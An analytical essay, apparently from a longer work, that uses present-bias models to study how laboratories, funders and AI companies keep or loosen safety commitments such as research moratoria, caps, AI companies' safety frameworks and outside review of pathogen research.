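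If the ten laboratories averaged their estimates before deciding, the chance of wrongly publishing would fall below 0.1 per cent. In practice, the gain would be smaller because laboratories read the same papers and share many errors. The opposite problem arises when any one laboratory can veto a step, because the most pessimistic laboratory then decides.

### How new information can mimic a reversal

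The most direct test for present bias is whether a decision changes as its date approaches even though no new information has arrived. But something relevant nearly always changes over several months, and outsiders may not know about it.

The direction in which people change their minds might reveal present bias. *Time Preferences*, a set of lecture slides from Columbia University, describes thirsty people choosing between juice and twice as much juice five minutes later. About 60 per cent took the smaller amount when it was available at once, but only 30 per cent did when they had to wait 20 minutes for it. Random changes in taste should shift choices both ways, so they don't easily explain this one-sided pattern.

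However, news can shift most decisions in the same direction. Suppose many laboratories refuse a step worth 100 because its expected loss is 120. Each later runs a test that has an 80 per cent chance of lowering the expected loss to 95 and a 20 per cent chance of raising it to 220, which averages 120. About four fifths of the laboratories will then decide to go ahead and the rest will still refuse, even if all of them are patient and count the whole loss. This pattern is especially likely with rare catastrophes, because most news about them is mildly reassuring and only occasionally terrible.

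Strack and Taubinsky (2026) prove in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* that if people may have received information between the two dates, and their preferences have a single peak, their choices rule out consistency only when the later ranking of two options is always the reverse of the earlier one. In the example, every laboratory would have to change its mind. News could not explain that, because test results that are all below 100 cannot average 120.

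The problem also affects experiments that measure beta from changes in how people divide work between two weeks. Strack and Taubinsky show that the average change reflects both beta and anything people learn about how unpleasant the work is. People with a beta of 0.89 would make the same average change as fully consistent people who typically found the first week's tasks about 12 per cent more burdensome, relative to the second week's, than they had expected.

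Prices can help distinguish present bias from a response to news, because news can change individual prices but should not change their average. Suppose an investigator asks each laboratory for the smallest payment, made on the day of the step, that would persuade it to go ahead, and that laboratories value the payment immediately. In advance, all of them ask for 20. After the test, patient laboratories would pay 5 to go ahead if the loss is 95 and ask for 120 if it is 220. Weighted by the chance of each result, they still ask for 20 on average. Laboratories with a beta of 0.7 would pay 33.5 in the first case and ask for 54 in the second, so on average they would now pay 16.

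It is hard to infer present bias from when laboratories publish or companies release products. In *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, Heidhues and Strack (2021) consider people who can complete a task at any time before a deadline, with a net benefit that varies unpredictably. If the chance of completing the task never falls as the deadline approaches, then for any degree of present bias, including none, some pattern of benefits would produce the same data. A late safety report or an early release is therefore weak evidence of present bias unless the investigator also knows what the team stood to gain.

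### Two further tests

An investigator can also ask whether the team would accept a binding rule in advance. A sophisticated present-biased team should agree, even if it has to give up something small in return, but a naive one will see no need, and neither will a patient team with noisy forecasts. A team that fears a rival will refuse a rule that binds it alone but may welcome one that binds everybody, so the investigator should ask about both. Agreement is more convincing if the team has to give something up, because otherwise it may agree just to please its funder.

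Another test is to change when a charge is due. In the running example, a researcher with a beta of 0.7 values the step at +16 on the day. An immediate charge of 20 lowers this to −4, so the researcher refuses. Adding 20 to the later loss instead lowers it to 100 − 0.7 × 140 = +2, so the researcher still goes ahead. A patient researcher would respond equally to both changes.

People who discount the future at a constant rate also prefer to pay later, so the investigator should repeat the question with two future payment dates. Under the beta-delta model, present bias does not affect that choice. A laboratory will also object more to paying now than later if it is short of cash or expects to close before the later bill arrives.

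| Explanation | Changes its mind without news? | Binds itself alone in advance? | Does an immediate charge deter it more than a later one? | Suitable remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias, foreseen | Yes | Yes | Yes | A binding rule it chooses |
| Present bias, unforeseen | Yes | No | Yes | A rule or deadline set by others |
| Unknown chance that a promise fails | No | No | Only if the later charge may never fall due | Firmer promises |
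| Uncertain timing | Only as hopes of an early result fade | No | Little | Fixed dates |
| Noisy forecasts | Yes, as the reward becomes clearer | No | Little, if the charge is known | Better forecasts and time to think |
| Steady impatience | No | No | Yes, for future dates too | A decision by people who discount less |
| Considered preference for speed | No | No | Little | Public debate about the risk |
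| Harm to others left out | No | No | Little | Making the team answer for the harm |
| Most optimistic of many | No | No | Little | Pooled estimates or a joint decision |
| Fear of a rival | Only on news of the rival | No, unless rivals are bound too | Little | Shared rules or changes to credit |

These tests cannot distinguish a considered preference for speed from disregard for other people's losses or excessive optimism. To do that, the investigator has to check whose losses the team's calculation includes and compare the team's estimate of the risk with other people's. Several causes may be present at once.

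### An invented laboratory decision

Suppose a virology laboratory considers in March whether to run an experiment that would make a virus more transmissible. The experiment would take place in September. The director and the safety officer record a benefit of 100, mostly immediate, and an expected loss of 120 a year later. They decide against it. In September, a new containment test reduces the expected loss to 110, and the director wants to go ahead.

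The director says the test changed the decision. But the loss is still 110, which is more than 100, so a patient director who accepted these figures would refuse. If the test had reduced the loss to 90, the change of mind would not have been evidence of present bias. The safety officer can tell these cases apart only because they wrote down the figures in March.

The safety officer then asks whether the director would approve an identical experiment next March. The test result applies equally to both experiments. With a beta of 0.7, today's experiment is worth 100 − 0.7 × 110 = +23 to the director, while next March's is worth 0.7 × (100 − 110) = −7, so the director refuses it. Strangers would bear the harm in either case, so disregard for them cannot explain the difference, and neither can a general preference for speed. A new rival might explain it, but the safety officer finds none.

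Noisy forecasts could still explain the director's haste, so the safety officer asks whether the director would run the experiment with a fixed charge of 25. The director would cancel if the charge were due immediately, because the experiment would then be worth −2. If it were due in a year, the director would go ahead, because 100 − 0.7 × 135 = +5.5. The laboratory has plenty of cash and the director knows the exact charge in both cases, so present bias is the more likely explanation.

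In March, the director had also rejected a rule requiring an outside committee to approve any change to the decision, saying it was unnecessary. This director is unlikely to ask for such a rule next time, so the funder would have to impose it. Before concluding that only a rule will help, the safety officer could ask the director to spend a day working through how an escape would unfold. If the director then cancelled the experiment, poor forecasting was probably part of the problem, and the laboratory could repeat the exercise before similar decisions.

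## Commitments made in advance: moratoria, caps and safety thresholds

The virology laboratory's funder could have banned the experiment in March, when the director still opposed it. In the running example, a decision-maker with a beta of 0.7 values the step at −14 while planning, so they welcome a ban, which is worth 14 to them. On the day of the step, they value it at +16, and the same ban is an obstacle. Whether the ban holds depends on the consequences of breaking it and on who can lift it.

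### How large a penalty must be

If B is the immediate benefit, E the expected loss one period later, and delta is 1, a penalty F deters the step when:

- **Paid at once:** F > B − βE
- **Paid one period later:** F > B/β − E

In the running example, an immediate penalty must exceed 16 to deter a violation. A penalty that arrives one period later must exceed about 23, because the decision-maker counts only 70 per cent of it. If the authorities catch one offender in four, these figures rise to 64 and about 91.

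People who set their own penalties can easily set them too low. Suppose the researcher expects to have a beta of 0.8 on the day, so they predict that the step will then be worth 100 − 0.8 × 120 = +4. They promise to pay 5 at once if they take it, which should be enough to deter them. But on the day their beta is 0.7 and the step is worth 16, so they take it and pay the penalty. By the long-run standard they lose 25, whereas without the promise they would have lost 20.

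*When Commitment Fails* reports a field experiment in which low-income savers chose their own instalment plan and the penalty for abandoning it. Savings rose considerably on average, but 55 per cent of the savers defaulted and lost money, possibly because the penalties they chose were too small to keep them to the plan.

A penalty has no effect if the decision-maker can cancel the rule just before acting. A notice period makes this harder while still allowing the rule to be changed. Suppose an exemption takes effect one period after the request. Asking today for permission to act next period is worth −14 to the researcher, so they don't ask. If a test has reduced the expected loss to 90, the request is worth 0.7 × (100 − 90) = +7, so they ask. A naive researcher might still file a request every period, just in case, and a hyperbolic discounter would need a much longer notice period.

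Whether someone seeks a one-time exemption from a commitment or its permanent repeal is a clue to their motive. A present-biased person wants an exemption today but is content to leave the ban in place for next time. Someone who wants to abolish the ban permanently probably has another reason, unless a quiet exemption is impossible to get.

### What a binding rule gives up

A ban also prevents people from acting on good news. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) analyses this problem for a person who is tempted to spend too much now but will learn something relevant before deciding. If outsiders could verify the news, a contract could depend on it, so the difficulty arises when only the tempted person knows it.

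Suppose the expected loss is equally likely to be 60 or 120, and a laboratory learns privately which it is on the day it is due to take the step. With a beta of 0.7, it goes ahead in both cases unless something stops it. The table gives the value of four rules with beta set to 1.

| Rule | When the laboratory acts | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Total ban | Never | 0 |
| Complete freedom | Always | 10 |
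| Immediate fee of 17 for acting | Only when the loss is 60 | 11.5 if the fee is wasted, 20 if someone else can use it |
| Permission only if outsiders confirm a loss below 100 | Only when the loss is 60 | 20 |

Here a total ban is worse than no rule at all. It would be better only if the chance of the good news were below one in three.

The fee works slightly better than leaving the choice free, even when the money is wasted. In *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, Ambrus and Egorov showed that the best commitment can include such wasteful penalties even with only two possible states of the world, correcting Amador and colleagues, who had concluded that it never does.

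Many decisions are about how much to do, and for these a cap can replace a ban. In the savings model, the planning self values consumption now and later at θU(c) + W(k), where θ measures how useful present consumption turns out to be. When the time comes to spend, the person maximises θU(c) + βW(k) instead, and so acts as the planning self would if θ were larger by a factor of 1/β. When θ is near its maximum, the person wants to spend more than the planning self would approve for any possible θ. No private information could justify the excess, so the planning self loses nothing by forbidding it.

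Amador and colleagues show that, for a wide class of distributions of θ, the best rule is a minimum level of saving with complete freedom above it. The minimum starts to bind at the value θₚ that satisfies:

θₚ/β = E[θ | θ ≥ θₚ]

The right side is the average θ among the cases that the rule constrains.

The same mathematics could describe a laboratory that divides staff time between experiments, which bring rewards immediately, and safety work, which brings them later. Suppose U and W are logarithms and θ is equally likely to take any value from 0.5 to 1.5. With a beta of 0.7, θₚ is about 0.81, and the best rule limits experiments to 54 per cent of staff time. This limit binds in roughly seven years out of ten. With a beta of 0.9, the limit is 58 per cent and binds in fewer than three years out of ten. At a beta of 0.5 or below, the planner should fix the exact division in advance.

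Amador and colleagues point out that the argument applies beyond present bias, to people who ignore the harm their consumption does to others and to governments that like spending more than their citizens do. A cap could therefore restrain a laboratory that counts only part of the harm it might cause, although whoever sets the cap would have to count all of it.

Their extension to many periods assumes that each period's news is independent of the last period's. Danger usually persists, so an experiment that looks risky this year will probably look risky next year. Halac and Yared study present-biased governments facing persistent shocks, where circumstances may change greatly after a rule is set.

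### The precautionary principle as a temporary cap

The precautionary principle is, roughly, that society should restrain activities that might do irreversible harm, even before scientists have settled how dangerous they are. *Precaution, Information and Time-Inconsistency* (Martimort and Guillouet, 2020) defines it more narrowly, as capping actions for a fixed period during which nobody can adjust the cap. One of the paper's examples is Switzerland's 2017 decision to ban genetically modified crops for four years. The Swiss parliament has since extended the ban.

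In the model, a decision-maker gains ζx − x²/2 at each moment from an action of size x, such as burning fuel. Someone who ignored the future would choose x = ζ. Past actions build up a stock, and once the stock passes a tipping point, the chance of catastrophe per year jumps and stays high.

If the decision-maker knows where the tipping point lies, or would notice crossing it, they keep to their original plan and a cap only does harm. They depart from the plan when they could cross the tipping point without noticing. While planning, they discount later benefits for the chance that a catastrophe will have struck by then. If none has struck when the later date arrives, they start the calculation again and choose larger actions than they had planned. This happens with beta equal to 1, so the cause is separate from present bias.

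Martimort and Guillouet prove that a temporary cap helps if the decision-maker would otherwise start with large actions and then reduce them. This happens when the tipping point is unlikely to be close, because early restraint then seems unnecessary. The cap stays fixed, whatever people learn in the meantime, and should end when the decision-maker would choose the capped level without it.

In a later paper, *Acting in the Darkness* (2024), Guillouet and Martimort attribute the problem to what decision-makers can observe. They show that if each decision-maker can see what earlier ones did, they can reconstruct the right beliefs and follow the best plan without a cap. If they can see only the accumulated stock, they are too cautious, because they remain too confident that the tipping point is still ahead and worth avoiding. A cap would not correct that error. The paper's summary calls the effect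 on welfare minor, based on simulations that the 2024 version offers only on request.

A February 2026 revision of *Acting in the Darkness* studies a single decision-maker's best plan and leaves institutions to a companion paper. There, in *Institutional Design For Environmental Acts* (2026), Guillouet and Martimort blame the biased beliefs of successive office-holders. The tipping point lies either at the very start, with probability q, or at a known distance ahead. Years without a catastrophe are evidence for the second possibility. If q is 30 per cent and crossing brings a 10 per cent yearly danger, ten quiet years reduce the probability that society has already crossed to:

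0.3e^(−1) / (0.7 + 0.3e^(−1)) ≈ 14 per cent

In the model, each new office-holder ignores this evidence and starts from a fixed belief p. If p is above q, they think society has probably crossed already, see little point in restraint, and act too boldly. The best short-lived rule at the start sets the action at:

xᵣ = σ(0) + (p − q)/(1 − p) × M

Here σ(0) is what office-holders would choose freely, and M measures how the value of optimism changes as the stock grows. M is negative when the more distant tipping point is very near or very far away, so the rule is a cap. If p is below q, the sign reverses and a minimum may be better, because office-holders are too timid. In 2020 the same economists observed that nobody sees such a "reverse" precautionary principle in practice, and treated this as a reason to doubt political explanations of the ordinary precautionary principle.

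Whether a cap is right can therefore depend on what later decision-makers will wrongly believe. The model also suits dangers with a tipping point better than others. Further actions add no danger once that point has passed, so people who believe past harm has already crossed it can reasonably act more boldly. An experiment that might release a pathogen carries its own risk each time, so a laboratory isn't justified in taking that risk just because it thinks the field has already been reckless.

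Guillouet and Martimort suggest that independent agencies with long horizons, or a legal duty to keep learning from experience, would reduce the need for blunt caps. Such agencies could pass on what they learn from years without a disaster, though those years provide very little information about a rare danger.

### Whether people bind themselves

Some people accept restrictions on their own later choices. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) offered 710 clients of a Philippine bank an account that locked up their savings until they reached a date or amount they had chosen. It paid the same 4 per cent interest as an ordinary account. Just over 28 per cent accepted. After a year, average savings among everyone who received the offer had risen by 81 percentage points more than in the control group, a difference of only about 8 dollars per person.

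The clients could not unlock the money themselves. The bank allowed early withdrawal, with documented proof, for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move away. Nobody used these exceptions in the first six months. Women whose answers to hypothetical questions suggested present bias were more likely to open an account. Men showed a similar pattern, but it was too weak to be statistically reliable.

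Usually only a minority of people accept a commitment when offered one. In *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, Laibson (2015) offers an explanation that doesn't assume people are unaware of their bias. He considers a person with a beta of 0.7 who must do a chore at some point. The chore's cost varies daily around an average of 20 dollars, and each day of delay costs 5 dollars.

If the cost of the chore is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40 dollars, a sophisticated person will wait until it falls below about 15. The chore and the delays will then cost them roughly 16 dollars on average. A binding promise to do the chore at the first opportunity would cost an average of 20 dollars, so they prefer to remain free to procrastinate. If each day of delay cost 15 dollars, remaining free would cost about 21 dollars on average, and they would want the binding promise. If delay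 cost much more than that, they would do the chore promptly without a promise.

Partial naivety further reduces demand for commitment, as does a modest set-up fee. Laibson concludes that people will often want commitment only when it is free or nearly free. This is discouraging for voluntary safety rules, because a laboratory that binds itself gives up much more than a little time or money.

Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, cast doubt on what it means when people accept a commitment. They offered 1,248 members of an American gym a choice between 80 dollars outright and 80 dollars only if they visited at least 8, 12 or 16 times in four weeks. The conditional offer could never pay more, yet 64, 49 and 32 per cent chose it, respectively. Members randomly assigned the 12-visit incentive made about 3.5 more visits.

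The experimenters also offered 80 dollars for visiting fewer times than each threshold, and between 27 and 34 per cent of members chose this offer. About half of those who signed up to exercise more also signed up to exercise less, which is hard to explain as self-control. Telling members how much people overestimate their attendance reduced demand for the contracts to exercise more. Carrera and colleagues attribute part of the demand to mistakes in valuing the offers.

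The previous section suggested asking whether a team would give something up to bind itself. These results weaken that test, since many people gave up a guaranteed 80 dollars for reasons apparently unrelated to their present bias. A funder could also offer a rule that nobody with self-control problems should want, as the gym experiment did.

Carrera and colleagues estimated that gym members had an average beta of 0.55, while members believed it was 0.84. Someone with those values in the running example would expect to refuse the step, though only narrowly, and so would set no penalty. When the day came, the step would be worth +34 to them and they would take it. Even in the gym study, people who took the contracts lost $8 to $19 on average, depending on the threshold, mainly because many missed their targets.

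Naive people may nevertheless end up under useful rules. In *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, Laibson (2018) suggests that people join organisations whose members have done well, without understanding that restrictions helped. A naive researcher might choose a strict institute because its staff seem content and successful. But choosing this way favours rules that benefit members. If a catastrophe would mostly harm outsiders, a lax institute could look just as attractive for decades.

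### The Asilomar pause

In July 1974, the American biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to observe a moratorium on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that some of the products might spread disease. They wanted to do this kind of work themselves, and Berg had already postponed one of his own experiments after other scientists objected.

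The letter also called for an international meeting, which took place in February 1975 at Asilomar in California. About 140 people attended, most of them scientists. They agreed that most of the work should resume under precautions matched to its estimated danger, and that the most dangerous experiments should wait. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, turned this approach into guidelines for the laboratories it paid for.

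No authority had imposed the pause, so any laboratory could have broken it, at the risk of its reputation and perhaps its future grants. Scientists appear to have observed the pause widely, and its design probably helped. It lasted only about seven months before the meeting, covered a few kinds of experiment, and applied to rivals at the same time, so nobody had to watch a competitor publish while they waited.

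The end of the moratorium is poor evidence of present bias. The organisers had planned from the beginning to reconsider it at a meeting, where participants discussed new safeguards, including bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. They were therefore not simply changing their minds about the same risk once the experiments became possible. But many of those who voted to resume the experiments stood to gain from them, so their judgment of what was safe enough deserved outside scrutiny.

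NIH relaxed the guidelines from 1978 onwards, after several years without a known accident. Researchers had also tested the feared hazards directly in experiments, which gave much better evidence than the absence of accidents. The relaxation was permanent and applied to whole categories of work, which fits a change of belief better than a wish to run one particular experiment.

### Bird flu and the American funding pause

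The dispute over H5N1 bird flu research, which delayed two papers in 2012, also led to a voluntary pause. That January, 39 influenza researchers, including the leaders of the two teams behind the papers, agreed to stop for 60 days any work on making the virus more transmissible. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the research and to let governments review the rules.

The researchers extended their pause, which lasted a year in all, although present bias would lead us to expect them to end it early. Extending it may have been easier because the two leading teams had already finished their main experiments and submitted their papers. They already had most of their reward, the 100 in the standing example, and were giving up only the next one.

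The signatories could lift the pause themselves and risked little more than criticism by doing so. In January 2013 they announced its end in countries that had settled the conditions for the research, and said that scientists elsewhere, including those with American funding, should keep waiting. The estimated danger had not obviously changed. The researchers said the pause had served its purpose, which was consistent with what they had announced at the outset. Rivalry may have mattered too, since researchers in some countries could now move ahead of others, but the public record doesn't show how much.

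The decision to publish involved a clearer change of mind. In December 2011, a US biosecurity advisory board recommended leaving key details out of both papers. In March 2012 it approved revised versions, one unanimously and the other by 12 votes to 6. Its members said that the manuscripts were clearer and that they had received more information about risks and benefits. One dissenter, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained that the meeting's agenda had favoured publication. The members would get no scientific credit from the papers, so present bias in favour of publishing is an unlikely explanation. New information and institutional pressure are both more plausible.

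In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for "gain-of-function" research on influenza, SARS and MERS, meaning work that could reasonably be expected to make these viruses more transmissible or more harmful. It also asked scientists who already had grants for such work to stop voluntarily. Accidents with dangerous microbes at federal laboratories that summer had increased public concern.

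This time officials, not the researchers, could lift the rule, and they could exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security. NIH exempted some projects. Other researchers who broke the pause risked losing federal money, usually a much larger immediate loss than disapproval. Laboratories with other funding, including foreign ones, could continue.

During the pause, officials commissioned a long study of risks and benefits. In December 2017, the government replaced the pause with case-by-case review of proposed projects. Officials gained no publications by lifting the pause, and they changed the rule for future projects as well as current ones. The decision therefore looks more like an exchange of commitment for flexibility than a failure of self-control, though the review may still have been too lenient.

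### Mirror-image bacteria

Scientists have the best chance of agreeing on a ban while the reward is still remote. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules of ordinary life. Such organisms might evade immune defences and predators, and might be impossible to contain. The scientists recommended that nobody create them without compelling evidence that they were safe, and that funders refuse to support the attempt.

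The scientists who called for a ban on creating mirror organisms thought the technology was at least a decade away. The credit for creating one and the harm from it were therefore both in the future, so present bias gave nobody a reason to oppose the ban. Some of the scientists had a stake in the field, and one of them, Kate Adamala, had given up her work towards a mirror cell.

No single body imposed this recommendation, so none can lift it. Each funder and government decides for itself whether to follow it, and so far the main penalties for ignoring it are lost grants and standing. These may be enough while nobody is close to succeeding, but they will be weaker against a team that expects to succeed next month or one that has private money.

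The scientists left room for research on mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as medicines. This avoids much of the loss a ban would cause, but someone still has to decide where research should stop. Each step towards a complete mirror-image organism could produce a publication and add only slightly to the danger. If a ban applies only to the last step, people will have to enforce it when the reward is nearest and several teams may be ready to take that step. A limit on an earlier step would be easier to enforce but would block more research that is harmless.

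The recommendation is recent and the organism cannot yet be made, so the situation in which present bias would appear has not yet arisen.

### AI companies' safety frameworks

Several AI companies have made conditional promises about models they have not yet built. Typically, a company names a dangerous ability, such as giving substantial help with making biological weapons, and describes the safeguards it will have in place before it releases a model with that ability. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to define risk thresholds and not to develop or release any model whose risks they could not keep below them.

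Anthropic published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023, promising to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. OpenAI published a trial version of its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023, under which it would release only models whose risk, after safeguards, was "medium" or lower. Google DeepMind introduced its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. All three companies have since revised these documents.

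| Revision | Tightened or added | Loosened or made conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Clearer ability thresholds and more internal checks on compliance | Routine testing every six months instead of three; weaker safeguards possible if a rival crosses a threshold without equivalent ones |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | More detailed security levels; a plan for AI that deceives its overseers | Adoption may depend on whether other companies do the same |
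| OpenAI, April 2025 | More explicit criteria for which abilities to track | Persuasion no longer a tracked category; requirements adjustable if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | No major addition | Security standard for its next level no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Regular risk reports, some outside review and a published safety plan | No general promise to stop on its own; the strictest measures become recommendations for the whole industry |

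Anthropic broadened its clauses about rivals. In 2023 it allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and in consultation with governments. By October 2024, a rival's failure to match its safeguards could be enough to justify loosening them. In February 2026 the company said that some of the strictest safeguards were beyond what one company could achieve, and that governments had not acted as it had hoped. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping while competitors continued would not help anyone. The company still said it would consider delaying development if it led the field and judged the danger significant.

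Under its own clause, OpenAI would adjust its requirements only after confirming that the risk landscape had really changed, announcing the adjustment publicly, and satisfying itself that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It said it would handle persuasion through its rules for using its products. Google DeepMind argued that its precautions would protect society only if other developers took similar ones. In September 2025 it nevertheless added new dangers to its framework, including harmful manipulation, and extended its safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses.

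Arguments about rivals can persuade even a patient company that counts the whole loss to release a system. Suppose a rival will certainly release a system with an expected loss of 120, and a second release would add an expected loss of A. The company ends up with −120 if it holds back and 100 − 120 − A if it releases, where 100 is its gain from releasing. A patient company therefore releases whenever A is below 100, and one with a beta of 0.7 releases whenever A is below about 143. The decision depends mainly on A, which may be small if the rival has already made the same ability available to everyone, and large if each system could fail in its own way.

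Guillouet and Martimort's over-pessimistic office-holders reason similarly when they assume that the tipping point has already passed. A company that overestimates the danger its rivals have already created will drop its safeguards too soon. This is the case where an early cap helps, but a company with this mistaken belief has no reason to impose one on itself.

Anthropic's change of May 2025 fits present bias more closely because of its timing. The company narrowed its security standard about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Present bias could lead a company to plan on meeting a strict rule and then relax it as the launch approached, but so could discovering, while preparing for the launch, how hard insiders are to stop. The narrower rule also covered later models, whereas a purely present-biased company would have wanted an exception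 only for this one. This is only weak evidence against present bias, because an explicit exception would have been embarrassing.

The companies have also kept some promises when a release was close. Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before it had established that the model needed them. OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 for an agent that could use a computer on a customer's behalf. In both cases the company could add the safeguards and still release the product. If safeguards reduce the immediate benefit by 10 and the expected loss from 120 to 40, a company with a beta of 0.7 values a protected release at 100 − 10 − 0.7 × 40 = +62, compared with +16 for an unprotected one, so it needs no self-control to comply. A harder test would be a model that the company could not make safe enough at any acceptable cost and had to withhold.

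The companies can rewrite all three frameworks themselves. At Anthropic, the board approves changes after consulting a trust that is meant to represent the public interest. A company that rewrites its framework mainly risks criticism, the loss of some customers' or employees' confidence, and perhaps stricter laws. Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, and they can be fined up to 1 million dollars for breaking a published promise. They can still revise a framework fairly easily, because the law only requires them to give reasons within 30 days for any material change.

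A notice period would deal with this more directly. A company could agree that any loosening of a rule will apply only to models released at least six months later, and that an outside body can allow earlier changes in an emergency. If the company wants to loosen a rule because of present bias, it will have little wish to do so for a release that far away. If it has learned something new, it can still change the rule and lose only time. A company that fears a rival will object to even six months' delay unless its rivals accept the same notice period.

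## Review by people outside the project

Outside review gives the decision, or at least a say in it, to someone who gains nothing from going ahead that day, whereas a notice period delays the decision but leaves it with the people who want to go ahead.

In the standing example, a researcher with a beta of 0.7 values the step at +16 on the day, although its expected loss of 120 exceeds its benefit of 100. A reviewer may be just as impatient about their own rewards, but the credit for this step will go to someone else. Kölle and Wenner found no sign that people's generosity towards others changes as the date approaches, so the reviewer would probably give the researcher's 100 no extra weight for being immediate, compare it with the 120, and reject the step. A reviewer can also count harm to strangers that the researcher ignores, and counting that harm usually matters more than removing present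 bias.

Reviewers can err in the other direction, by being too cautious. People will blame them if a project they approved causes a disaster, but hardly anyone will notice a cure that never arrived because they refused a project. A reviewer who counts only a quarter of the benefit would value a step worth 400 at only 100, and so reject it if its expected loss were 120.

### Independence, power and timing

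The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has a checklist for overseeing activities where unlikely accidents could do far-reaching damage, such as nuclear power. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) applies it to pathogen research. Under the checklist, overseers need the ability to carry out reviews, enough technical expertise, structural separation from the people they oversee, and authority to enforce their requirements. They should also give key information to those most affected.

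The timing of a review can also decide its outcome. Suppose a facility costs 60 to build and would bring benefits of 100 and an expected loss of 50. Before construction, the project is worth 100 − 60 − 50 = −10, so an honest reviewer refuses. Once the builders have spent the 60, running the facility is worth 100 − 50 = +50, and the same reviewer approves. Both decisions are correct, so a team that wants approval has a reason to build first. A late refusal is also embarrassing, because someone has to admit that the money was wasted.

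A single review at the funding stage also has a drawback, because it does nothing about present bias later in the project. Funders usually assess a proposal years before anyone can publish the results. The reward is still distant, so present bias has little influence on what the researcher proposes, and the reviewer mainly helps by counting harm to others. The bias becomes stronger when the team could follow up a surprising result this week or has a paper ready to submit.

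### American rules on pathogen research

When the US government ended its funding pause in December 2017, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) introduced a framework for reviewing research on "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", which are dangerous pathogens that someone has made more transmissible or more harmful. If an agency such as NIH "reasonably anticipated" that a proposal would create or use one, it had to refer the proposal to a group of reviewers in the department.

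The funding agency made the final decision (Congressional Research Service, 2022), so the reviewers could not stop a project. The agency also decided which proposals the reviewers saw, and GAO complained that HHS had never defined "reasonably anticipated", so agencies could interpret the phrase differently.

In May 2024 the White House announced a policy that required special review for more studies but was narrower than an earlier proposal, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter controls, gave the policy an A minus. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that he was disappointed by how little the public would learn about the risky work.

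The new policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and called for a replacement policy within 120 days. The replacement came on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) divides the work into two main groups:

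- **Dangerous gain-of-function research:** The government will not fund work that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an agent more transmissible, weakening a vaccine's protection against it and recreating an extinct pathogen. The ban also covers mirror organisms.
- **Potential dangerous gain-of-function research:** Work that could produce one of these outcomes needs review by a single independent body, whose members must have no conflicts of interest. The body should normally report within 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases.

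The new body is more independent than its predecessor, but it too can only advise the funding agency. A bill sponsored by Senators Rand Paul and Gary Peters would go further. *Washington must protect Americans from dangerous biological experiments*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, supports the bill and argues that an independent commission should have the final say over risky grants.

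Researchers still judge their own proposals first. They must declare in writing whether the work falls into either group, and their institution must certify the declaration. The review body may randomly check up to a quarter of the negative declarations each year, and if one is false, the researcher or institution can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

If a project unexpectedly falls into the banned group, the researcher must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. This rule applies when present bias is likely to be strongest, but it relies on the researcher who is tempted to continue to notice the problem and report it. The policy mostly doesn't cover privately funded work, although institutions that receive federal life-science money must report such work each year.

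The new system was not yet working in the autumn of 2026, and as far as public notices show, the 2025 suspension remains in force in December. Under the policy, the suspension continues until agencies have issued detailed guidance and the review body exists. The body was due by 18 October, and the guidance has two deadlines, 17 November 2026 and 16 January 2027. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes with entries up to 16 November, still describes the research as paused until NIH sets its requirements.

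### Why reviewers saw so few projects

Only four projects went through the HHS review between 2017 and 2024. ASPR, the HHS office that coordinated the process, published the results in *Research Reviews*. Two of the projects were bird flu studies that had passed scientific review in 2013 and then fallen under the funding pause. The reviewers accepted both in 2018 on condition that the researchers made changes, and found no safer method that would answer the same questions equally well. The other two projects were referred in 2019 and 2024, and the reviewers judged their enhanced-pathogen work unacceptable as proposed. NIH funded the rest of the 2019 project but none of the 2024 one.

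In an older account of the 2019 project, HHS instead reported that the reviewers found some of the enhanced-pathogen work acceptable. Outsiders cannot easily determine which account is right, because HHS does not publish proposals it declined to fund.

All four projects had already passed peer review for scientific merit, but after the additional review none went ahead exactly as proposed. Very few projects reached that review, however. According to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), NIH officials said they supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving agents covered by rules on research that others could misuse. Most of these would not have made a pathogen more dangerous, so comparing that figure with the four reviewed projects exaggerates how much the reviewers missed. Applicants could also remove the risky part of a proposal before it reached HHS, which has not published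 how many did so.

Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, found the same pattern at journals and other funders. The American Society for Microbiology's journals gave extra security review to 3 of a sample of 16,000 manuscripts. *Nature*'s publisher flagged 28 of 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008 and rejected none of them for security reasons. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, flagged two grant applications between 2009 and early 2014 and turned down both on scientific grounds.

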